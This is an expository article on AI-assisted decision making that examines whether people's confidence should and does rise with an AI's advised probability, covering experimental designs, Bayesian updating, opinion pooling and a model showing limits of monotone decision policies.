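# Does people's confidence rise with the probability an AI advises? Evidence and rationality assumptions

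## What does it mean for confidence to move with the advised probability?

In AI-assisted decision making, a model estimates the probability of an outcome, such as a disease, a loan default or a new arrest, and a person makes the decision. The person has usually formed some view of the outcome before seeing the estimate. Much of the theory assumes that the higher the model's probability, the more confident the person becomes. This assumption combines several claims, some of which can be true when others are false, so an experiment designed to test one may be no use for testing the others.

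Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 60% chance of having a disease. The doctor then sees an AI model's estimate, which is 70% in one case and 90% in another, and gives a second probability. The initial 60% is the doctor's own confidence (h), the model's estimate for the same outcome is the advised probability (b), and the doctor's second probability is the revised confidence. The shift is the revised confidence minus the doctor's own confidence, so a doctor who ends at 66% has shifted by plus six percentage points. The letters come from *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023), which measures the shift in the same way.

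### Judge, see the advice, judge again

In the standard experiment, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system, a participant answers a question alone, receives advice, and answers again. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of people who receive advice from several AIs, calls it a classic framework that is widely adopted in research on human-AI decisions. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou asked people questions such as which of two cities a photograph shows. Participants answered on a slider running from "Definitely" one option to "Definitely" the other, and could move it after receiving advice.

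Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) ran a longer version in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process). Their 377 participants each saw 160 photographs of faces and used a slider to estimate the probability that the person shown was over 21. A pop-up then showed an AI's recommendation, and participants could change their answer. The slider had no preset position, so no default could influence the first answer.

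To observe a shift in someone's confidence, we need their answer from before the advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets and had to treat two kinds of study differently. Where the same people had judged the same cases with and without advice, they counted how often someone who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer. Where the advised people had given no unaided answer, they inferred the effect from a separate control group. Suppose 40% of the control group disagree with the AI about some case and only 30% of the advised group do. The inferred acceptance rate is then 10 out of 40, or a quarter. This rate describes the group as a whole, and no one in the advised group has a recorded confidence from before the advice, so we can't check whether people who would have started at 60% end higher after advice of 90% than after advice of 70%.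 In the studies with a separate control group, Berger and colleagues also set the acceptance rate to zero wherever the advised group had moved away from the AI. This is reasonable for a measure of acceptance, but it removes the cases needed to test whether confidence moves in the direction of the advice.

However, a shift measured after a recorded first answer may understate how far the same advice would move someone who had not yet committed to an answer. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of finding in X-rays of dogs. The eleven who saw the AI's output from the start reported 71% of the findings it flagged. The other eight, who had to enter a provisional diagnosis first, reported 65%. Those eight revised only 70 of 10,560 provisional answers, roughly one for every twenty that disagreed with the AI. The groups are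 small and the gap is modest, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### Paying for an honest probability

A number on a slider need not be what the person believes, so economists often pay participants by a scoring rule, a formula under which an honest probability earns the most. The usual choice at present is the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. Someone who reports probability $q$ wins with chance $1-(1-q)^2$ if the outcome occurs and $1-q^2$ if it does not. If the person's true belief is $p$, the overall chance of winning is

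$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2]+(1-p)\,[1-q^2] \;=\; 1-p(1-p)-(q-p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when $q=p$. A person whose true belief is 0.8 wins 84% of the time by reporting it honestly, 83% by reporting 0.7, and 80% by reporting 0.6.

Honest reports therefore pay the most, but only slightly more than nearly honest ones. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told people the exact chance that an urn was red and asked them to report it back. When participants saw the payment details, 41.5% of reports were false, compared with 21.7% when they were told only that honest answers maximised their chances. The false reports under full information leaned towards 50%. Kovach and colleagues therefore kept the formula out of their instructions. They also paid for only one answer, drawn at random from all the first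 and second ones, so that participants couldn't use one answer to hedge against the other. Even this design may be more complex than necessary. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found larger errors under the binarized rule than when they just asked, with no payment for accuracy.

In some studies, participants' rewards do not depend on the probability they report. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) uses a card game in which players see 21 cards from a pile of 65, guess the colour of a card picked from the pile, and state their confidence that it is red. They then see the AI's probability of red and revise their answers. They earn a point for a correct final guess and lose one for a wrong guess, so a player who believes red is 60% likely loses nothing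 by reporting 95%.

If a participant shades every answer halfway to 50%, they report true beliefs of 60% and 90% as 55% and 70%. The reported difference is 15 points instead of 30, but the higher belief still gets the higher report. Consistent shading therefore distorts estimates of how far confidence moves, but mostly doesn't affect whether it appears to rise with the advised probability.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

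A person who starts with confidence $h$ and sees the advised probability $b$ has revised confidence $r(h,b)$. "Confidence moves with the advice" can mean any of the following.

- Movement towards the advice: $r(h,b)\ge h$ when $b>h$, and $r(h,b)\le h$ when $b<h$.
- Monotonicity in the advice: if $b<b'$, then $r(h,b)\le r(h,b')$.
- Monotonicity in own confidence: if $h<h'$, then $r(h,b)\le r(h',b)$.
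- A correctly sized shift: $r(h,b)$ equals the share of cases in which the outcome occurs, among all cases with that $h$ and that $b$.

Suppose the doctor at 60% goes to 66% after advice of 70%, but only to 63% after advice of 90%. The doctor moves towards the advice both times, but the response is not monotone in the advice because the higher figure produces the lower answer. This is understandable, since the doctor might take a figure far from their own as a sign that the model has gone wrong. Now suppose the doctor instead goes to 55% after advice of 70% and to 58% after advice of 90%. This response is monotone in the advice, even though the doctor moves away from the advice both times. A doctor who expects this model to give 95% to anyone who is really ill could well read 70% as reassuring.

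Monotonicity in own confidence fails in a different way. The doctor might feel unsure at 60% and move two-thirds of the way to the AI's figure, whatever it is, but feel surer at 70% and move only a quarter of the way. If the AI advises 90%, the doctor goes from 60% to 80%, but from 70% to only 75%. Each response moves towards the advice and rises with it, yet the patient who first seemed more likely to be ill now seems less likely to be.

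A doctor who starts at 60% and always moves a tenth of the way toward the AI's figure ends at 61% after advice of 70% and at 63% after advice of 90%. The doctor passes all three tests of direction and order, but 63% may still be wrong. If the AI's figure is accurate and already reflects everything the doctor knows, the right answer is 90%.

Someone who ignores the AI completely also passes those three tests, because each allows ties. Researchers can therefore find no violations even if the advice had no effect. Ties are common. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which people saw whether an AI had been right and then restated how accurate they expected it to be. In 67.3% of trials, the stated belief did not change. These beliefs were about the AI rather than an outcome such as a disease, but an unchanged answer is hard to interpret in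 either case, because people may have rounded their answers or not bothered to report a small change.

Papers use "monotone" for different properties, so two papers can both report monotone behaviour without sharing a finding. Kovach and colleagues use "consistency" for movement towards the advice and "monotonicity" only for monotonicity in a person's own confidence. They could not have tested monotonicity in the advised probability, because their AI gave only "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21" as advice. In the 2023 paper by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, "monotone" describes a decision policy under which raising a person's own confidence, the advised probability or both never turns a yes into a no.

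The weight of advice, psychologists' most common measure of influence, does not show whether confidence rises with the advised probability either. Vodrahalli and colleagues define it as the shift divided by the gap between the advice and the first answer, $(r-h)/(b-h)$. Zero means no change, one means full adoption, a negative value means movement away from the advice, and a value above one means overshooting it. The doctor who goes from 60% to 66% after advice of 70% has a weight of 0.6. If the same doctor goes to 69% after advice of 90%, the weight falls to 0.3 even though the revised confidence is higher, so a falling weight is not evidence against monotonicity in the advice.

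### Confidence in a label is not the advised probability

Many AI tools output a label and a confidence in that label, such as "no disease, 90%". The advised probability of disease is then 10%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez explain in a footnote that a $b$ above 0.5 corresponds to the label "yes" with confidence $b$, and a $b$ below 0.5 to the label "no" with confidence $1-b$. Testing monotonicity on the unconverted numbers can give meaningless results. The example below shows this for a doctor who starts at 60% and always moves halfway to the advised probability.

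| AI's label and confidence | Advised probability of disease | Revised confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No, 90% | 10% | 35% |
| No, 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Yes, 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Yes, 90% | 90% | 75% |

Revised confidence rises at every step down the middle column. But if an analyst sorts the same four cases by the AI's stated confidence, revised confidence averages 55% both for the two cases at 60% and for the two at 90%, so the doctor appears to ignore the AI's stated confidence.

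The person's own answers also need to be converted to the probability of one fixed outcome. When a doctor switches from "yes, 60% sure" to "no, 55% sure", their stated confidence falls five points, but their probability of disease falls fifteen, from 60% to 45%. In *More Isn't Always Better*, participants gave a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Together, these answers can be ordered from a firm no to a firm yes, which is enough to test direction and monotonicity. But we cannot use them to test whether a shift is the right size, because the scale doesn't define what probability a 5 stands for.

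### Calibration, odds and the size of a shift

An AI is calibrated when its probabilities match frequencies. For example, the outcome occurs in 70% of the cases to which it gives 70%. Calibration is a property of averages, so an AI can be perfectly calibrated and still give the wrong probability in every case. This happens in the card game, where the AI's figure takes one of twelve values, from 1/13 to 12/13. Each value goes with two kinds of pile, one with a larger share of red cards than the figure and one with a share smaller by the same amount.

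Calibration also doesn't determine how confident the doctor should end up. Suppose a calibrated AI gives each of 100 patients a 70% probability of being ill, so 70 of them are ill. Before seeing the advice, the doctor had put 40 of these patients at 60%. Twenty-two of those 40 are ill, as are 48 of the other 60. For a patient in the group of 40, the correct revised confidence is therefore 22 out of 40, or 55%. A doctor who moves from 60% to 55% has shifted by exactly the right amount, but away from the AI's 70%.

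Percentage points are also an awkward unit for measuring how far confidence moves. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability of its absence, $p/(1-p)$, so 60% is odds of 1.5 and 90% is odds of 9. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, works on odds by multiplication. If a test result is three times as common among the ill as among the healthy, it triples the odds of illness. A doctor at 60% then moves to odds of 4.5, or 82%, and a doctor at 90% moves to odds of 27, or 96%. The same evidence moves one doctor by 22 percentage points and the other by 6, but it raises the log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) by about 1.1 for both.

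Measured in percentage points, people who start near 0% or 100% will seem to respond too little even when they respond perfectly. Switching to log odds doesn't change whether confidence rose or fell, or which of two reports is higher, because log odds rise whenever the probability does. But it can greatly change how large a shift looks. Going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, and a report of 100% makes them infinite, so no finite amount of evidence should move the person afterward. Reports near 100% are common enough to matter, since 14.1% of first answers in the experiment by Kovach and colleagues were between 96% and 100%.

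## Should a rational person become more confident whenever the advised probability is higher?

A rational person should usually become more confident when the advised probability is higher, but this depends on what they believe about the advisor. They treat the AI's figure as evidence, much like a test result, and ask how much more often that figure appears when the outcome occurs than when it doesn't. If a model gives 90% six times as often to ill patients as to healthy ones, and 70% only twice as often, a doctor should be more confident of illness after seeing 90%. If 70% were the stronger sign of illness, the doctor should be more confident after seeing 70%.

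### Bayes' rule for advice

Write $Y=1$ if the outcome occurs and $Y=0$ if it does not. Let $I$ be everything the person knew before seeing the advice, so that own confidence is $h=P(Y=1\mid I)$. For a rational person, the revised confidence $r$ after advice $b$ satisfies

$$\frac{r}{1-r}\;=\;\frac{h}{1-h}\times\frac{P(b\mid Y=1,\,I)}{P(b\mid Y=0,\,I)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio of the advice. In the philosophy paper *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) accept this equation as the correct standard but doubt that people can apply it. A person would need a view on how often the advisor gives each possible figure, both when the outcome occurs and when it doesn't. Nobody has such a view about an advisor they have just met. The number of possibilities to consider also grows quickly. With two yes-or-no propositions and one advisor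 who reports probabilities in quarters, the person has to assign probabilities to 140 possibilities. With two advisors who report in tenths, the number exceeds 300,000. Each of the simpler rules below gives the same answer as Bayes' rule under certain conditions.

Because the person's prior odds do not depend on the advice, revised confidence rises with $b$ exactly when the likelihood ratio does, with the person's information held fixed. Statisticians call a rising likelihood ratio the monotone likelihood ratio property. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, brought it into economics to give "good news" a precise meaning. He calls one observation more favourable than another if it leads to a better distribution of beliefs from every prior that leaves some doubt. He proves that higher observations are always more favourable exactly when the likelihood ratio always rises. Many textbook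 distributions have this property, including the normal distribution with an unknown mean, so it is easy to take for granted.

With only two outcomes, if advice of 90% multiplies the odds by six and advice of 70% doubles them, then 90% leads to the higher final probability whether a doctor starts at 5% or 60%. The exception is when the doctors' own information changes what they expect the AI to say, because the number that multiplies the odds (the likelihood ratio) then differs between doctors.

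### Calibrated advice from an independent source

Suppose an AI is calibrated, and the outcome occurs in a share $\pi$ of all cases (the base rate). Someone who knows nothing else about a case starts at $\pi$ and, because the AI is calibrated, should end at $b$. Putting both numbers into Bayes' rule shows what the likelihood ratio must be:

$$\frac{P(b\mid Y=1)}{P(b\mid Y=0)}=\frac{b/(1-b)}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

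This ratio always rises with $b$, so a person with no information of their own should always be more confident when a calibrated AI advises a higher probability.

To extend this to someone who does have information, we need a further assumption. Conditional independence means that once the outcome is known, the person's information tells us nothing more about what the AI will say. Among patients who really are ill, for example, the ones who worried the doctor are no more likely than the rest to get a high figure from the AI. The likelihood ratio is then the same as before, and

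$$\text{revised odds}=\frac{\text{odds}(h)\times\text{odds}(b)}{\text{odds}(\pi)}.$$

The doctor's own confidence also has to be calibrated if the answer is to match how often patients turn out to be ill.

If the base rate is 50%, its odds are 1, so dividing by them changes nothing. A doctor who is 60% confident has odds of 1.5, and advice of 70% has odds of 2.33. The product is 3.5, or 78%, which is higher than either probability. Easwaran and colleagues call this synergy and defend it with an example from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor is 97% confident in a drug dosage, and an equally qualified colleague independently arrives at the same dosage with 96% confidence. Averaging the two figures would make the first doctor less confident because a colleague agreed. Multiplying the odds raises the first doctor's confidence to about 99.9%, because two careful people are unlikely to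 both be wrong.

Now suppose that only 10% of patients have the disease, and the doctor, again at 60%, sees advice of 30%. Although 30% is lower than the doctor's estimate, it is three times the base rate, so the AI has evidence of illness. The likelihood ratio of that evidence is $0.43/0.11$, or about 3.9, which raises the doctor's odds from 1.5 to 5.8 and the doctor's confidence to 85%.

The doctor was right to move away from the advice. The doctor's confidence still rises with the advised probability, since advice of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% leads to confidence of 42%, 60%, 77% and 85%. Under these assumptions, a rational person moves away from the advice whenever it lies between the base rate and their own confidence, which in this clinic means any figure between 10% and 60%. An experimenter who counted such moves as errors would be marking correct answers as wrong.

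Easwaran and colleagues use the term "break-even point" for the reported probability that should leave everyone's confidence unchanged. In their example, friends planning a beach day in Southern California all know that 80% of days there are sunny. If one of them reports an 80% chance of sun, the others learn nothing new, but a report of 70% should make them less confident of sun. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) gives a more extreme case, in which two independent experts both report 50% and the person combining their forecasts doesn't know whether the base rate is $x$ or $1-x$. If the base rate is 10%, both experts have found evidence for the outcome and the combined forecast should be 90%, whereas if the base rate is 90%, it should be 10%.

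Someone who multiplies the two odds but forgets to divide by the base rate counts the base rate twice, as *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) points out. In the clinic with the 10% base rate, a doctor who makes this mistake arrives at 39% instead of 85%. The doctor's confidence still rises with the advised probability, because dividing every answer's odds by the same number doesn't change their order.

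Differences in base rates can also make a rational person's confidence appear to fall as the advised probability rises. Suppose the doctor works in two clinics, with base rates of 10% and 50%, and starts at 60% with a patient in each. Advice of 30% in the first clinic should raise the doctor's confidence to 85%. Advice of 50% in the second is uninformative because it matches the base rate, so the doctor should stay at 60%. An analyst who sorts the cases by initial confidence and advised probability will see lower final confidence after the higher advice, even though the doctor updated correctly both times. Under Bayes' rule, confidence rises with the advised probability when the person's other information is the same, but the doctor may have reached 60% for the two patients from different information.

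### When the person and the AI share information

Conditional independence is a strong assumption when a doctor and an AI look at the same X-ray. A more general formula lets them share some of their information. Let $s$ be the probability that the shared information would justify alone. If whatever else each of them knows is independent, given the outcome and the shared information, and each has reached the right probability from what they know, then

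$$\text{revised odds}=\frac{\text{odds}(h)\times\text{odds}(b)}{\text{odds}(s)}.$$

Both $h$ and $b$ already include the shared evidence, so we divide by its odds once to avoid counting it twice. If the doctor and the AI share only the base rate, then $s=\pi$ and we get the previous formula. If the AI knows everything the doctor knows, all of the doctor's information is shared, so $s=h$ and the doctor should adopt $b$. Easwaran and colleagues illustrate this with two people who agree on a probability before one goes out to gather more evidence and the other stays at home. The one at home should accept whatever probability the other brings back. If instead the doctor knows everything the AI knows, then $s=b$ and the doctor should ignore the advice.

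How much the evidence behind two reports overlaps can greatly affect how confident a person should be. At a base rate of 50%, two independent reports of 80% warrant 94% confidence, but two that rest on the same evidence warrant only 80%. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Updating on the evidence of others*, explain that for opinions about objective chances, multiplying another person's probability distribution by one's own in effect adds their evidence to one's own. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, illustrate this with two test runs of a model, one with 12 failures in 20 tasks and one with 18 in 20. Multiplying the resulting distributions gives the same answer as a single run with 30 failures in 40. This is correct if the runs used different tasks, but it counts any shared tasks twice. Radiologists given AI advice appear to make a similar mistake.

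We cannot infer how much two judges' information overlaps from the fact that both are calibrated. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives an example with two weather forecasters. Suppose a period is split into three equal parts, and it rains on two-thirds of the days in the first and last parts but never in the middle. The first forecaster gives a one-third chance of rain in the first two parts and a two-thirds chance in the last. The second gives a two-thirds chance in the first part and a one-third chance in the other two. Both are perfectly calibrated, but they both say one-third only in the middle part, when it never rains. The formula for independent judges would put the chance of rain on those days at 24%.

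Overlap between a person's information and the AI's can also mean that a higher advised probability should lower the person's confidence. Calibration guarantees that the likelihood ratio rises with the advised probability only for a person who has no other information. If the person's own information is correlated with the AI's, the ratio may fall over some range. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez have proved that even with calibrated advice, the best decisions sometimes require a policy that is not monotone.

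### Three rules that pass the same test

People might multiply odds, but they might also take a weighted average of their own probability and the AI's, or adopt the AI's figure. The table shows the final confidence under each rule for a person who starts at 60%, using equal weights for the average.

| Advised probability | Multiply odds (base rate 50%) | Multiply odds (base rate 10%) | Average | Adopt |
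|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39% | 85% | 45% | 30% |
| 50% | 60% | 93% | 55% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% | 97% | 65% | 70% |
| 90% | 93% | 99% | 75% | 90% |

Revised confidence rises with the advised probability in every column, so an experiment that finds this pattern does not show which rule people follow, or that they follow Bayes' rule at all.

Averaging may look like the least Bayesian of the three, but it can be exactly right. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, derived it from Bayes' theorem for a decision maker who has specified only the average opinion they expect from the experts, and who requires their updating formula to meet a consistency condition. Romeijn (2020), in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, works out the case of one advisor. If the person puts weight $w$ on the advice and $1-w$ on their own view, the average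 agrees with Bayes' rule exactly when the likelihood ratio of the advice is

$$\frac{1-w+w\,\dfrac{b}{h}}{1-w+w\,\dfrac{1-b}{1-h}}.$$

The numerator of this fraction rises with $b$ and the denominator falls, so Milgrom's condition holds. But the formula also requires the person to expect, before seeing the AI's figure, that it will on average equal their own confidence. Romeijn finds this natural for someone who trusts the advisor, since a person who expected a higher figure should already have raised their confidence.

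A person should not expect an independent AI's figure to match their own confidence on average. Suppose the base rate is 50% and a calibrated, independent AI only ever gives 70% or 30%. A person at 60% should expect to see 70% with a chance of $0.6\times0.7+0.4\times0.3=0.54$, so the AI's figure will average 51.6%. If the person multiplies odds, they end at 78% or 39%, and these answers, weighted by their chances, average 60%. If they take the midpoint instead, they end at 65% or 45%, which average 55.8%. They could then predict, before seeing any advice, that it will lower their confidence by about four points on average, which a rational person can't do. The midpoint rule still passes the test of monotonicity, because the person's final confidence is higher when the AI gives 70% than when it gives 30%.

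Tammet and colleagues describe a situation that does call for averaging two probabilities, because only one of them answers the right question and nobody knows which. In their example, a question about "Cambridge" might mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts, and two sources each give a probability based on a different reading. A person who suspects that the AI has analysed another patient's scan is in a similar position.

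A simulated betting game shows how much a bettor can lose by choosing the wrong rule. In each round, the bettor splits all their money between yes and no in proportion to their stated probability, at even odds. The score is the average growth in bits, where one bit means that the money has doubled. With two independent sources, multiplying odds earned 0.415 bits per round and averaging earned 0.326. After 100 rounds, that gap would leave the averager with about 1/478 of the other bettor's money. In the Cambridge case, averaging earned 0.060 bits per round and multiplying lost 0.025. Both rules are monotone in both settings, so monotonicity can't show which one a person should use.

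Researchers who record only the final yes or no can learn even less. Tammet and colleagues prove that equal averaging and multiplying odds (without a base-rate correction) both give an answer above 50% in exactly the same cases, when the two probabilities add up to more than 100%. The table's first and third columns of answers show this. A person at 60% who sees 70% says yes under either rule, though multiplying odds gives 78% and averaging gives 65%.

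One way an experimenter can tell the rules apart is to give advice that matches the person's own confidence and look at the revised probability. At a base rate of 50%, two independent judgments of 60% justify 69% confidence, whereas averaging the two or adopting the advice leaves the person at 60%. Easwaran and colleagues make the same point about two friends who are each 60% sure that Montevideo is the capital of Uruguay. If averaging were the right response, agreement could never count as evidence.

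However, even this test depends on what the person believes about the base rate. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* considers a rule for someone who doesn't know it, which multiplies the odds but uses the average of the two forecasts as a guess at the base rate. If the person's own confidence is 60% and the advice is 70%, the guess is 65%. The rule's answer is also 65% to the nearest point, the same as simple averaging. If both figures are 60%, the person stays at 60% under either rule. The two rules give noticeably different answers only when the advice is further from the person's own confidence. If that confidence is still 60% but the advice is 90%, the first rule gives 82% and averaging gives 75%.

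### When a higher figure should lower confidence

The most direct exception is an advisor who tends to be wrong. Easwaran and colleagues call such advisors anti-experts and suggest that most of us know of political pundits or film critics who qualify. Their rule for an anti-expert swaps the advised probability $b$ with $1-b$, so advice of 90% divides the person's odds by nine. The higher the advised probability, the less confident the person becomes.

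Reversals can also occur when the underlying relationship runs in the expected direction. In one of Milgrom's examples, a firm's profit is the sum of a worker's effort, which ranges from 0 to 0.9, and luck, which adds either 0 or 1. For any given luck, more effort means more profit. But a profit of 0.1 implies an effort of 0.1, while a profit of 1.0 implies good luck and no effort, so the higher profit should lead an observer to infer less effort.

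An AI's advice can work in the same way if malfunctions sometimes produce extreme figures. Suppose the base rate is 50% and the AI has an 80% chance of working properly. When it works, it is calibrated and gives 70% or 30% in nine cases out of ten and 95% or 5% in the rest, with high and low figures equally common. When it is broken, it gives 95% or 5% at random, regardless of the truth. The person can't tell whether the AI is working and has no other information about the case.

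Advice of 70% can come only from a sound advisor, so it warrants 70% confidence. Advice of 95% can come from a sound advisor or a broken one. In 1,000 cases, a sound advisor gives it about 40 times, and the outcome occurs in 38 of them. A broken advisor gives it about 100 times, and the outcome occurs in 50. The outcome therefore follows advice of 95% in 88 of 140 cases, or 63%, so a rational person should be less confident after advice of 95% than after advice of 70%.

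The likelihood ratio falls from 2.33 for advice of 70% to 1.69 for advice of 95%. People whose own information is independent of both the advice and the advisor's condition should therefore be less confident after advice of 95% than after advice of 70%, whatever their initial confidence. Someone who starts at 60% should move to 78% after advice of 70%, but only to 72% after advice of 95%.

People who find advice of 95% surprising should also be quicker to suspect a fault in the advisor. After seeing that advice, a person who started at 90% should put the chance that the advisor is sound at 41%, while a person who started at 10% should put that chance at 10%. Bayes' rule already includes this discount, so advice that is far from one's own view needs no extra one. Both people should multiply their starting odds by 1.69.

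The reversal in this example occurs only if the advisor is fairly unreliable. With the other numbers unchanged, it disappears if the chance of a fault is below one in nine. It also disappears if a sound advisor gives extreme figures in half of its cases instead of a tenth, because advice of 95% then warrants 80% confidence. The reversal requires a broken advisor to favour extreme figures. If it chose at random among all four figures, advice of 70% would warrant 68% confidence and advice of 95% would warrant 70%.

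This advisor is not calibrated overall, since events it rates at 95% happen only 63% of the time. If someone relabelled its 95% figures as 63% and its 5% figures as 37%, the advice would be calibrated, and a person with no other information would become more confident as the relabelled figure rose. But users see the original figures and may have good reason to doubt them. If a participant in an experiment is less confident after 95% than after 70%, we can't call this irrational without knowing what they believed about the advisor. A researcher could remove much of the ambiguity by telling participants how often events given each figure have happened. A participant who accepts that events rated at 95% happened 95% of the time, and whose own information is independent of the AI's, has no rational grounds for being less confident after 95% than after 70%.

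## Why do models of AI-assisted decisions assume monotone responses, and what follows?

A theory of AI-assisted decisions has to assume something about how people respond to advice, because otherwise the advised probability is only a label. Someone who had learned what each label meant for each kind of case would decide just as well if the AI displayed colours instead of percentages, so the theory would give no reason to prefer one way of reporting probabilities over another. Assuming that people follow Bayes' rule exactly is unrealistic, because they would need to know how their own information overlaps with the AI's, and few people do.

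Monotonicity is a compromise between these. It requires only that a higher probability, whether the person's own or the AI's, never makes the person think the outcome less likely. With a fixed base rate, people who multiply odds, average, adopt the AI's probability or ignore it all meet this requirement, so anything proved about monotone responses applies to all of them. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez built their 2023 model on this assumption. Their main result is that a perfectly calibrated AI can still give advice that nobody who responds monotonically can use to full effect.

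### The model

Each case has two sets of features. The AI model, a classifier, has access only to the first set, while the person has access to both. A hospital's classifier might receive a scan and blood results, while the doctor has these and has also talked to the patient. The classifier uses its features to compute the advised probability $b$. The doctor forms their own confidence $h$ from all the available information, then sees $b$ and makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to treat.

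The doctor sees everything the classifier sees, so a perfect reasoner in the doctor's place would not need the classifier. The AI can help because the doctor's confidence is a single number that leaves out much of what the scan contains. In the model, the decision depends on the case only through $h$ and $b$, and a decision policy assigns a yes or a no to each combination of the two.

The person receives a utility $u(a,y)$ that depends on the decision ($a=1$ for yes) and the outcome ($y=1$ if it occurs). A yes must be better than a no when the outcome occurs, and a no must be better when it doesn't. Someone who gives the outcome probability $p$ and wants the highest expected utility should then say yes whenever $p$ is above

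$$p^*=\frac{u(0,0)-u(1,0)}{[u(1,1)-u(0,1)]+[u(0,0)-u(1,0)]}.$$

If treating an ill patient gains nine units and leaving a healthy one untreated gains one, the doctor should treat when the probability of illness is above 10%. If the two gains are equal, the threshold is 50%.

Under a monotone policy, if everything else is held fixed, raising either figure or both never turns a yes into a no. A doctor who treats one patient at 60% and, late in a long shift, sends another home at 70% has not necessarily broken this rule, because the two cases differ in more than the probability.

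If the doctor's revised confidence never falls when $h$ or $b$ rises, and the doctor treats whenever it exceeds a fixed threshold, the policy must be monotone. But a monotone policy doesn't imply monotone confidence. The doctor who ended at 66% after advice of 70% but at 63% after advice of 90% would still treat the patient both times if the threshold were 50%. Assuming monotone decisions at one threshold is therefore weaker than assuming monotone confidence. If decisions were monotone at every possible threshold, confidence would have to be monotone too. This doctor's decisions fail that test, because at a threshold of 64% the doctor would treat after advice of 70% but not after advice of 90%.

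### Calibrated advice that monotone policies cannot fully use

In the blog post *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2024) accepts that calibration should be enough for good decisions when the decision maker has only the prediction to go on. But organisations usually keep a human expert involved because they expect the expert to have information the model lacks. As Hullman remarks, if we wanted people to trust the predictions blindly, we could automate the decision.

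Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that when a person has other information, there are decision problems in which the AI is perfectly calibrated and yet every monotone policy does worse than the best policy. Their proof uses three levels of the person's own confidence and three levels of advice. The version below uses round numbers and covers 600 patients, spread evenly over six of the nine possible combinations. Each cell gives the share of patients who are ill.

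| Doctor's own confidence | AI advises 40% | AI advises 50% | AI advises 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% ill | no patients | no patients |
| 50% | 20% ill | 80% ill | no patients |
| 60% | 80% ill | 20% ill | 80% ill |

Both the doctor and the AI are calibrated. For example, the doctor gives 300 patients a 60% chance of being ill, and 80 + 20 + 80 = 180 of them are. The AI gives a 40% chance to a different but overlapping group of 300, of whom 20 + 20 + 80 = 120 are ill. In the other rows and columns, the share of patients who are ill also matches the stated probability.

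Suppose each correct decision earns one point, so the doctor should treat anyone whose chance of illness is above 50%. A doctor with no AI treats only the patients at 60% and is correct for 360 of the 600 patients, an average score of 0.60. An AI deciding alone would treat only the patients at 80% and would also score 0.60. With both figures available, the best policy is to treat only the three groups in which 80% are ill, which scores 0.80.

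That policy isn't monotone. When the AI advises 50%, the doctor should treat the patients for whom the doctor's own confidence is 50%, of whom 80% are ill, but not those for whom it is 60%, of whom only 20% are ill. A monotone policy that treats the first group must also treat the second. The policy also violates monotonicity in the bottom row because of the same 20% group, since the doctor should treat when the AI advises 40% but not when it advises 50%.

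A doctor with a monotone policy therefore has two options. If the doctor also treats the 20% group, 20 decisions in that group are correct instead of 80, and the total falls from 480 to 420. If the doctor leaves that group untreated, the two 80% groups it clashes with must also go untreated, and the total falls to 360. The best monotone score is 420 out of 600, or 0.70. The doctor alone scores 0.60, so a monotone doctor gets only half of the possible improvement from the AI.

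Requiring monotonicity in only one of the two inputs would still leave the doctor's score at 0.70. A policy that was monotone only in the advice would be limited by the clash along the bottom row, and one that was monotone only in the doctor's own confidence would be limited by the clash in the middle column.

The pattern in the table could come from information that the doctor and the AI share. Perhaps some scans have a shadow, left by an old injury, that looks like a sign of disease. The shadow raises the doctor's estimate to 60% and the AI's to 50%, but few patients with the shadow are ill. Other patients reach 60% because of something they told the doctor. The AI doesn't have that information and gives many of them only 40%, but most of these are ill. So when this doctor's estimate is 60%, an AI estimate of 50% suggests that the shadow has misled them both.

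Under Bayes' rule, a doctor whose own estimate is 60% multiplies the odds by 2.67 when the AI advises 40%, divides them by six when it advises 50%, and multiplies them by 2.67 when it advises 80%. For someone with no information about the patient, the likelihood ratios for the same advice are 0.67, 1 and 4, which rise with the advised probability, as calibration guarantees.

The theorem proves that such problems exist but does not show how common they are. They would hardly matter if they arose only from contrived tables, so we need a way to measure how close a real person and a real AI come to this situation.

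### Alignment and its error

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call an AI aligned with a person if the true chance of the outcome never falls when own confidence and the advised probability both rise or stay equal. In symbols, whenever $h\le h'$ and $b\le b'$,

$$P(Y=1\mid h,b)\;\le\;P(Y=1\mid h',b').$$

Alignment depends on the cases, the AI and the person's first judgments, not on how the person responds to the advice. Researchers can therefore measure it without showing anyone the AI's probabilities, provided they record those probabilities, the person's own confidence and the outcomes.

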